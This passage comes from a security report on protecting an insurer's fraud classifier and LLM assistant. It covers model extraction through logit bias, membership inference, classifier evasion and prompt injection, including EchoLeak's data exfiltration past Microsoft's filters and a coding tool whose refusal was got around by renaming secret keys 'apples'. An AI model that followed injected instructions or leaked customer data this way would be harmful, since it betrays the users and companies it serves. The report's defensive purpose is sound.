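The attacker sees only the scores, but he can build row C by adding multiples of rows A and B, and he could build the row for any other prompt the same way. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which he can build all the others. Here it is 2, which is also the model's width. In a real model, the rank cannot exceed the width, because every row comes from that many hidden numbers. Once the attacker has sent more prompts than the width, and they are varied enough, the rank equals the width.

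Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every row look slightly independent. The researchers therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The same calculation also gives the weights in **W**, but with the hidden numbers mixed together in an unknown way.

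The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers boosted four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with an unboosted fifth, and subtracted the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the full list of scores.

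Researchers found the width of OpenAI's ada model, 1,024, for $1 and recovered its last layer for $4. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost $2,000, but did not extract it. OpenAI confirmed the widths, which makes this evidence unusually firm.

OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. Carlini and colleagues suggest, among other defences, refusing requests that use both the bonus and the probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the bonus would stop this attack but also break programs that use it to control the form of an answer. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer alone.

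Their method would not reveal the width of the insurer's classifier. The classifier returns one score per claim, so the table has only one column and its rank is 1 whatever is inside the model. But an attacker could calculate the weights of a simple classifier from its scores. Suppose the insurer used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total to a score. With 30 inputs, there are 31 unknown numbers, and the attacker could solve for them with exact scores for 31 suitably varied claims. If he saw only whether the insurer paid or investigated each claim, he would need many more claims, because each answer would show only which side of the threshold the claim fell on.

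### Working out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. An attacker who guesses correctly about the customer with the burst pipe learns little more than that she once made a claim. If a model were trained only on cancer patients' claims, a correct guess would reveal a person's diagnosis.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. Early versions used one confidence threshold for every record, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). But a $200 claim for a broken window may look obviously genuine whether or not the model has seen it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deals with this by setting the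 comparison separately for each record:

1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many models of his own, some with the record and some without it. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes these "shadow models" as sharing the target's design and training method.
2. He asks each one for *p*, its confidence in the record's true label, and converts it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains that the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
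3. He fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
4. He queries the real model and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If the ratio is above his threshold, he concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the converted value for the burst-pipe claim averages 3 in shadow models trained on the claim and 2 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The insurer's classifier gives the claim a fraud score of 0.05, so its confidence that the claim is genuine is 0.95, which converts to 2.94. That value is about six times as likely if the claim was in the training data as if it was not.

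If the attacker will accept only one false accusation in a thousand, he needs a converted value of at least 3.55, which means a fraud score below 0.03. A model trained on the claim would give such a score only about 14 per cent of the time. If his two curves are accurate, he can't do better with another rule. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) cites the mathematical result that a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most true members at a fixed rate of false accusations.

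Training the shadow models takes most of the attack's computation. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that takes less because it needs only models trained without the record. The attacker still needs an exact score and data similar to the insurer's.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of attacks that infer whether someone was in the training data. Suppose two attacks are tested on 10,000 people who were in the data and 10,000 who were not. The first labels 6,000 of the members and 4,000 of the non-members as members. It is right 60 per cent of the time, but 40 per cent of the people it labels as members were not in the data, so the label is weak evidence about any one person. The second labels only 100 members and 10 non-members as members. It is right 50.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but 91 per cent of the people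 it labels as members were in the data.

The second attack is the one customers should worry about, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent or less. The second attack's true-positive rate in the example is 1 per cent. By this measure, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

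A language model can also reveal the training records themselves. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages it had memorised word for word. The insurer can mostly avoid this risk by not training its assistant on customers' conversations. If the application looks up a policy record when the customer asks about it, ordinary permission checks control who sees it, which they can't do for a record already in the model's weights.

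### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes the customer's claim. For any set *S* of possible trained models, private training guarantees that:

P(result in *S*, with her claim) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the main limit. The guarantee also holds if the two datasets are swapped.

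Now let *S* contain every model that would lead an attacker to say "her claim was in the data". The probability on the left is then his true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is his false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true-positive rate is at most about 0.74 per cent plus δ. In the burst-pipe example, the attacker's true-positive rate would drop from 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The limit holds for every possible attack on that one trained model, even if the attacker has stolen the weights. He could make very few accusations, but if half the people he tests were in the data, as many as 88 per cent of those accusations could still be right.

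Large values of ε give little protection. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, any ε above about 6.9 allows a true-positive rate of 100 per cent. This is a practical problem for the insurer because it retrains monthly, and each new classifier reveals a little more about the same claims. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so if an attacker could query four monthly versions, each trained with ε = 2, the combined guarantee would be only ε = 8. More careful accounting can give a lower total.

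To train a neural network privately, developers limit how far each record can move the weights at every step, then add random noise. This can make the model less accurate. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights released in September 2025, from scratch with ε of at most 2. VaultGemma answered about 11 per cent of the questions correctly in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered about 40 per cent. On easy science questions, VaultGemma scored about 52 per cent and Gemma 3 about 73 per cent. Google likened VaultGemma's overall ability to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. When Google gave VaultGemma the openings of training documents, it found no sign that the model had memorised the rest.

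The insurer would probably lose less accuracy than this, because its classifier has few inputs and 10 million records to average out the noise. Private training hides rare patterns, so the loss would fall mainly on cases such as a new type of fraud that appears in only 20 claims.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* found that LiRA's success was closely related to the ratio of a model's average error on new data to its average error on training data. The insurer can therefore watch for leakage with much less computation by calculating this ratio every month, which takes minutes. A sharp rise would suggest that the classifier has begun to memorise claims, but a low ratio would not guarantee that any one customer's data is safe.

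### Getting a false claim past the classifier

Evasion leaves the model alone and changes the input. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the fraud classifier uses only three facts:

*z* = −2 + 0.25 × (amount in thousands of dollars) + 1.2 (if the policy is under 30 days old) + 0.5 × (number of earlier claims)

The model converts *z* to a fraud score using 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A man with one earlier claim falsely claims $8,500 for a burst pipe on day 20 of his policy. His *z* is 1.825 and his score is 0.86, above the 0.7 that triggers an investigation. If he waits and dates the leak on day 31, *z* drops to 0.625 and the score to 0.65, and the insurer pays. To get the same result by changing only the amount, he would have to reduce the claim to about $4,500.

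The claimant could see at once from the model's weights that waiting was the easiest change to make. Without them, he might find out by luck or from a friend whose claim was approved.

In 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber demonstrated this kind of attack on CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used machine learning to decide whether a file was malicious. They turned on its detailed logging, which exposed the scores behind its decisions, and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game. They added text from the game to malicious programs, which still worked, and the software then let through nearly 90 per cent of a sample of 384. Cylance confirmed the flaw and issued a fix.

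Real attackers have since automated the trial and error. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic does not say whether those products used machine learning, so the case is better evidence of how persistent attackers can be than of a weakness in models.

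The best-studied defence is adversarial training. During training, developers search for small changes that fool the model, then train it on the altered examples with their correct labels. The standard test uses small colour photographs and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of its range. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported one of the best results up to then, with a model that classified about 94 per cent of unaltered photographs and about 74 per cent of altered ones correctly. The best ordinarily trained models classify about 99 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly but have almost no protection against an attack this strong. Later models may have improved on these figures.

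A claim form has no clear equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. The insurer could change the dates and amounts in known fraudulent claims and keep the "fraud" label. Some of the altered claims would look just like honest ones, so a classifier trained on them would send more honest customers to an investigator.

Cleaning inputs before classification has a poor record. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully or partly defeated seven of nine recently published defences for image models, including one that tried to remove an attacker's changes from each image before classifying it. They adapted their attacks to each defence, which the original tests had not done well enough.

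The insurer can do better by choosing which facts the classifier uses. It can take the number of earlier claims from its own records instead of asking the claimant. It can also replace the sudden cut-off at 30 days with an effect that fades over six months. In the example, waiting from day 20 to day 31 would then lower the score only from 0.84 to 0.83. But honest customers whose policies are between one and six months old would get higher scores, so the insurer would investigate more of them.

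### Defences that work against each other

Adversarial training, a defense against evasion, can make a model leak more about its training data. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal found that it raised the advantage of a membership inference attack over random guessing by as much as 4.5 times. This is probably because the model learns to give the right answer for each training record and everything close to it, which makes those records stand out more from others.

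Private training may reduce that leakage, but the noise it adds makes it harder for the model to learn the altered examples. It also limits the influence of any one record, which helps the insurer if the record is poisoned but means the model learns less from a rare fraud.

Few people have tested larger combinations of defences. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defences, got 11 working in a common system, and tried about 700 combinations there. Some defences interfered with others, and the result depended on the stage of development at which engineers applied each one and on the order within a stage. The insurer should therefore measure fraud detection, evasion and leakage again each time it adds a defence, instead of relying on the scores each defence achieved alone.

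### What the insurer should do

The first defence should be to make the model's outputs less detailed. Claimants already see only a payment or an investigation, but the score may be leaking elsewhere, as it did from Cylance's logs. An engineer should check for it in the data that the website sends to a claimant's browser, the repair firms' portal and any error messages, which would take a few days. Hiding the score would make all three attacks slower, although researchers have built membership attacks that need only the model's final decisions on many altered versions of a record.

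Vague outputs can conflict with fairness, because a customer under investigation may have a legal right to an explanation. The insurer can tell her that it needs to verify the plumber's invoice without revealing that the threshold is 0.7 or that new policies score higher. A person, not the classifier, should make any decision to refuse her claim.

The insurer should next set limits per account. For claimants, it should count claims by policy, bank account and repair firm together, because a fraudster can open several accounts. Reaching the limit should trigger a review, not a refusal, since an honest family may file three claims after a storm. Staff accounts need a limit too. If an investigator normally looks up 40 scores a day, an account that looks up 2,000 may be collecting examples to train a copy of the model.

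Query monitoring should look for the same claim resubmitted with small changes, such as a photograph used in two claims or an invoice resubmitted a month later with a lower total. Software can easily compare images and text, but someone has to examine the matches, so the insurer should start with a strict setting for matches to keep the number of alerts manageable.

Human review near the threshold is the strongest control against a fraudster who has learned what passes. Suppose 2,000 claims a month score between 0.6 and 0.7, and the insurer sends a random tenth of them to investigators. At two hours each, the 200 reviews would take 400 hours a month. A fraudster whose claims always score in that range would have a better-than-even chance of being reviewed within seven claims. He also couldn't tell whether he was investigated because his wording had failed or by chance, so he would learn less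 from each attempt. If he learns to score below 0.6, only the smaller random sample of all passed claims can catch him.

The insurer can leave private training for later. Its claimants never see scores, and knowing that a claim is in this dataset usually reveals little, so the loss of accuracy on rare frauds is hard to justify. That would change if the insurer gave the classifier to another insurer or a repair network, which could then query the model as often as it liked, outside the insurer's account limits and monitoring.

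## Containing prompt injection in applications built on language models

Fooling the fraud classifier gets one false claim paid, but someone who fools the insurer's assistant can do anything the assistant can do. As first built, the assistant can open any policy record and send email to anyone.

The insurer's list of threats includes a repair firm that hides a line in its invoices telling the assistant to email out other customers' records. When a customer uploads such an invoice and asks whether her policy covers the total, the application puts the whole text into the prompt, and the model requests a lookup of other policies. The application runs the lookup, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then requests an email, which the application sends, and the customer sees only an answer about her cover.

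The theft requires three things: untrusted input, private data and a way to send that data out. The invoice puts the firm's text in front of the model, the policy database holds the private data, and the email tool sends it out. If the insurer removes any one of them, the theft fails even if the model follows the instruction. The way out is the easiest to overlook because data can also leave through a link that the customer clicks or a picture that her browser loads from an outside address.

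### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot send out confidential data, a flaw the firm called EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the trust boundaries crossed in an attack on Copilot. An outsider's email crossed the first when Copilot retrieved it to help answer an employee's question and put it in the same prompt as internal documents. Copilot could read everything the employee could, so only the model's judgment protected the company's files from the outsider's text. The data crossed the last boundary, between Copilot's answer and the internet, when the employee's device automatically loaded a picture from an address that contained the stolen data. The attack therefore worked without a click.

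Microsoft had controls at these points: a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sources for images. The researchers got past all of them. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch any outside address on request.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to do anything, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no attacker who had used the flaw. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that a widely used product was open to this kind of theft, but not evidence that anyone lost data.

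Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024, that let an attacker hide inbox data in a link, which the employee then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security had found another way to extract data. Amazon took a blunter approach to a comparable flaw in its business assistant and stopped making links clickable.

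Data can also leave through the provider's servers. In 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, when connected to a Gmail account, visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. The insurer should turn off any provider-run browsing tool unless the assistant needs it.

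A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 involved an agent even more like the insurer's assistant. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Tamir Ishay Sharbat, of the security firm Zenity, built a copy of a real company's customer-service agent and sent it a series of emails. The agent replied with records from its customer database. Microsoft, whose software he had used to build the agent, blocked the prompts he had used. His colleague Michael Bargury thinks rewording them would get around the block.

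### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Bargury's doubt is reasonable because a language model has no equivalent of parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart in a database.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre worries that experienced web developers will expect prompt injection to have a fix like the one for SQL injection, and will build applications as if they already had it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the method was first described, and became rare only after many thefts had led to safer defaults. He thinks prompt injection could follow the same course without ever getting as complete a fix.

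Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. Another Zenity researcher asked the programming tool Cursor to find secret keys, and it refused. When she called the keys "apples" and described how they begin, Cursor found them.

David C advises assuming that an attacker who can get text to the model has direct access to all its tools, and asking what the worst result would be. If a company can't accept the risk that remains after limiting those tools, he suggests that the company may not have a good use for a language model.

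### Filters and repeated attempts

Filters still stop many attacks, but their published success rates can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

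Two of the 12 defences are common and easy to add. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. A fixed set of known attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these defences, but an automated search that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. A repair firm would have fewer resources. But the more than 500 participants in an online contest also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

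Even a good filter fails eventually if an attacker can keep trying. If it misses 1 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent

The 1 per cent rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate for a test in which the attacker combined several known techniques, and calls it a meaningful risk. A repair firm could make 200 attempts by sending 200 invoices.

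Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured rates for Anthropic's Claude models with the rates that independence would predict from a single attempt. The first row is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second is from VentureBeat, and the last two are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

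| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

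The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts in every row, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated failures tend to occur in the same situations. The 87 per cent figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for an attacker who only repeats the same attack. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than predicted.

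The newest models are much harder to fool. In the benchmark where Opus 5 failed in 2.0 per cent of cases, Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, failed 16.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's next model, Astra, resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks in an automated test, up from 96.23 per cent. OpenAI trained Astra against the same family of automated attackers, so an outside attacker might succeed more often.

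Whether prompt injection succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 failed more than one time in six on a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers will try, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 2 per cent. The scenarios also did not test applications such as an insurer's assistant that reads invoices.

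Old test cases also make new models look more secure than they are. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) found that no attack succeeded on a selection of cases from existing benchmarks, even without a defence, but 17.5 per cent succeeded on newly written cases. Two filters each cut that rate to 7.5 per cent, but the agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks with one and only 40 per cent with the other. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 cases, too few for small differences to mean much.

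A filter that allows 90 per cent of tasks to be completed would be worth adding to the insurer's defences, but it should not be the only protection against a prompt injection in an invoice exposing 10 million records.

### Designs that assume the filter has failed

Sharbat noticed that agents often filter what comes in and what the user sees, but not what passes between the model and its tools. Ordinary software can check what passes between them, using rules that don't depend on how an attacker words a request.

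Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues build on this idea in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six designs and apply them to ten example applications, including an email assistant and a customer-service chatbot.

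The simplest protection, and the insurer's first control for this threat, is to give the assistant only the permissions of the logged-in customer. A stricter rule, which David C attributes to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, a plumber has no right to open the customer's policy or send email from the insurer, so the model shouldn't have those rights while it is reading his invoice.

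An application can use a separate model, with no tools, to read untrusted text. Given an invoice, this model returns only a date, a total and a trade chosen from a fixed list. The application checks that the total is a number and passes the three values to the main model, which never receives the invoice. A hidden instruction could still make the first model return the wrong total, but an email address doesn't fit in any of the three fields.

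A fixed plan stops injected instructions from adding or reordering steps. For the question about cover, the main model might plan three steps before anything opens the invoice: read the policy, read the invoice and write an answer. The plan has no email step, so an instruction in the invoice can't cause an email to be sent. But if the customer says, "Email my plumber the amount that my policy covers", the plan does include an email, and an instruction in the invoice could change what the email says or where it goes.

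### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes that gap by tracking the origin of every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires someone to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
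3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool runs, a rule checks the labels on everything the tool is about to receive, and allows or refuses the call.

In the plumber's case, CaMeL would label the amount "policy database, readable by the customer" and his address "uploaded invoice". The insurer might require that a recipient's address come from the customer or her account. CaMeL would then block the email, even if a hidden instruction had caused the second model to return a thief's address.

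It would also refuse if the invoice were honest, because the plumber's address would still come from the invoice. The customer would have to type the address herself. The main drawback of tracking data origin is that the rule can only check whether an address came from a trusted source, not whether the address is correct.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's labels can also miss a secret that affects which part of a program runs, and that repeated retries can reveal a secret one bit at a time. They built an agent on a system with mathematically proven rules for the flow of data. The agent resisted attack in 1,294 of 1,296 runs on a set of banking tasks.

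### The cost in completed tasks

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, provides the fullest comparison of defences. It tests seven defences with five language models on 90 cases in which an outsider tries to corrupt a task that the agent is already doing. In one case, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence stating that the refund should be $1,074.99, although the seller's platform has authorised $899.99.

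| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Marking outside text (spotlighting) | 98.7% | 15.6% |
| Repeating the user's request (sandwiching) | 98.5% | 10.4% |
| Removing suspected instructions (DRIFT's isolator) | 98.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, with a planned sequence of tools and a checklist | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| A list of permitted actions, written by a model (Progent) | 74.9% | 15.4% |
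| Checking that evidence supports each action (ARGUS) | 78.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate models and data tracking (CaMeL) | 13.3% | 1.3% |

The planned sequence and the permission list stopped fewer than one in ten of the corrupted actions that the agents attempted, because these attacks misuse a tool that the task needs. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, and only the amount was wrong. Both defences would work better against the hidden request for other customers' records, which requires actions outside the plan.

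In the two models the researchers examined closely, the isolator completely removed about four-fifths of the text that tried to give the agent a new goal, but only about a third or less of the false statements about facts, which look like ordinary evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a source has the authority to settle a question. For example, a plumber's invoice can establish what the plumber charged, but not what the insurer covers, which only the policy record can establish.

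CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, but it completed only one task in eight, a rate that would make most assistants useless. Some of its safety may come from completing so few tasks, which gave it few chances to issue a wrong refund.

Other tests found a much smaller loss of performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, an older benchmark, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's data rules halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking section. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL completed 27.5 per cent of tasks and let through 2.5 per cent of attacks.

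The differences probably come mostly from the tasks and from how strictly each team wrote the rules. Many of the Amazon cases require an agent to take an amount or a name from a document it opens halfway through the task, so a plan written at the start has to leave gaps for them. A narrow assistant that does the same few jobs should lose less than a general one. The insurer will have to measure the loss on its own customers' requests.

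Computing costs also rise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on 17 tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. CaMeL added $5.40 in model fees, and FIDES, a data-tracking system from Microsoft, added $76.07. These figures are a poor estimate of the assistant's costs, because reading a screen takes far more text than answering a question about a burst pipe. But they show that two systems built on the same idea can differ greatly in price.

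### Asking a person and closing the exits

Another option is to have a person confirm each serious action. The Amazon study did not test this, so it doesn't show how it would affect the number of tasks completed. The usual objection is that people approve requests by habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will let unsafe actions through, and that even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen.

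The insurer can reduce the problem by asking employees for approval less often. If the assistant sends 1,000 emails a day and an employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the work takes more than eight hours, and the employee approves almost every one. A better design sends standard emails to the customer's own address without approval and requires confirmation only for a new recipient. The application, rather than the model, should write the confirmation screen and show the exact address and document, because a model fooled by an injected prompt could describe a theft as a routine reply.

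The insurer can also test staff approvals by occasionally inserting a fake request that nobody should approve. If employees approve 60 of 100 fakes, the approval step is stopping fewer than half of the attacks that reach it.

Restricting outgoing connections works without anyone's attention. The server that runs the assistant should be able to contact only the model gateway, the policy database and the insurer's mail system. The web page that displays answers should load no outside pictures and show links only to pages on a short list. EchoLeak shows that someone also has to check whether any approved service will forward requests to other addresses.

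Limiting the agent's connections does not stop data from leaving by email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can put stolen data in a plausible message. The insurer therefore has to limit who the agent can email as well as what it can connect to.

### The assistant, redesigned

The insurer doesn't need all of CaMeL, because its assistant has only a few jobs. Engineers can write the plans in advance and let the model choose among them, which is close to the most restrictive design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

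| Function | First version | Redesign | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about cover | The model can look up any policy | The application fetches the policy of the customer who has logged in, and the model has no lookup tool | Answers about a relative's policy |
| Reading an uploaded invoice | The full text goes into the main prompt | A separate model returns the date, total and trade | Answers about anything else in it, such as the plumber's guarantee |
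| Sending email | Any text to any address | The application sends a standard document to the address on file | Emails in the assistant's own words |
| Emailing someone else | The model supplies the address | The customer types the address into a form and confirms the document | A few seconds, and addresses taken from an invoice |
| Showing links and pictures | Whatever the model writes | Links from a fixed list and no outside pictures | Links to other websites |
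| Requests with several steps | The model decides each step after seeing the last result | The model chooses one of eight plans before anything opens the invoice | Unusual combinations |

The application now sends the repair firm's invoice to a model that can't open records or send email. At most, the hidden line in the invoice can make the model report a wrong date, total or trade. The application takes the policyholder's cover limit from the policy record, so a false note about an extra $1,000 can't change it, and a person checks the invoice before the insurer pays.

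The customer could still paste in text from a scammer, and the main model would read it alongside her own policy. The model could then give her a false answer or tell her to call the scammer's number. It could not send him her record unless she typed his address into the form herself.

Suppose the first version could handle all of 1,000 typical requests. Of these, 50 are about other wording in an uploaded document, 40 need an unusual combination of steps, and 10 concern a relative's policy. The redesigned assistant would pass those 100 to staff and complete the other 90 per cent. At six minutes each, the 100 requests would take staff ten hours. The insurer can replace these invented numbers with real ones by sorting a week of old conversations by hand before it builds anything.

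## Testing before release and showing that the controls work

The redesigned assistant shouldn't be able to send one customer's record to another, but a developer may have left the old lookup tool connected, or the mail system may still accept any address. The insurer should test both applications before each major release. It should also decide before testing which results would stop the release, because people with a launch date to meet tend to find reasons to accept a bad result.

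### The order of tests

Cheap checks that a program can run overnight should come first, and red teaming last. Red teaming means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Two testers at $2,000 a day each would cost $40,000 for ten days, nearly a fifth of the insurer's security budget, and they shouldn't spend that time finding problems the overnight checks could catch, such as an open storage folder.

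The numbers in these pass conditions are the insurer's own choices. A manager can check each one without understanding the model.

| Test | What the insurer does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Scans packages, code and internet addresses | No working keys in the code, no server or folder that opens without a login, and no serious known flaw without a fix |
| Another customer's data | Creates 20 fictional customers, each of whom requests the policy, claims and conversations of the other 19 | The application refuses all 1,140 requests, and every customer can open their own records |
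| Restore | Rebuilds the claims database from a backup on an empty machine | Finished within eight hours, with the right number of records and matching hashes |
| Rollback | Puts last month's classifier back into service | Finished within 15 minutes, with the same scores as before on 1,000 saved claims |
| Fraud classifier | Takes 300 frauds that it caught and changes only what a claimant could change | At least 270 still score above 0.7, and results for honest claims are no worse than last month |
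| Assistant | Makes 3,000 varied attempts at prompt injection, then sends 1,000 ordinary requests | No record or email reaches the wrong person, and the assistant completes at least 900 of the ordinary requests |
| Red teaming | Gives two testers a customer's login and ten days to attack a copy of the whole product | The testers have no remaining way to read another customer's record or change a payment, including after they retest every fix |

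Several of these conditions include a request that should succeed. Without one, a server that was down would pass the test of whether a customer can read other customers' data, and an assistant that refused every question would pass the injection test. Scanners need a similar check. Equifax's scan missed its vulnerable portal, so the insurer should keep a deliberately outdated server on its test network and reject any scan that fails to find it.

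Someone who did not set up the backups should run the restore drill from the written instructions. That person may discover that the only copy of the decryption key was on the server the drill treats as lost. Rolling back to an older classifier can also fail, for example because the claim form no longer collects a fact that classifier needs.

### What Microsoft learned from red teaming

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. The team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The insurer's testers might start with a stranger reading a customer's medical report, then look at every route to that report, including the logs and the photograph store. Many well-known attacks would not apply to this product, although starting with a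 list of them would be easier.

The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones, and sometimes better. In one test, a model that accepted images usually refused a harmful request in text but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over an image. The insurer's testers should therefore hide instructions in photographs of burst pipes as well as in the text of invoices.

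Testers should also attack the software around the model. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component that could have let an attacker access internal systems with a crafted video. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Testing the model alone would have missed this flaw.

Microsoft built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of an attack, sends them in bulk and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to decide which harms matter, and on specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine. At the insurer, a program can detect an email to the wrong address, but a claims handler would have to judge whether an answer about water damage was dangerously wrong.

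The paper is a good guide to what to try but much weaker evidence of what red teaming achieves, because it selects five case studies from one company's work and doesn't compare later breaches in products the team tested with breaches in products it didn't test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed industry cases and research and warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A manager who receives a clean report should ask what the testers attacked, what access they had, how long they spent and what they left out.

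### What a clean result means

Suppose that all 3,000 injection attempts fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

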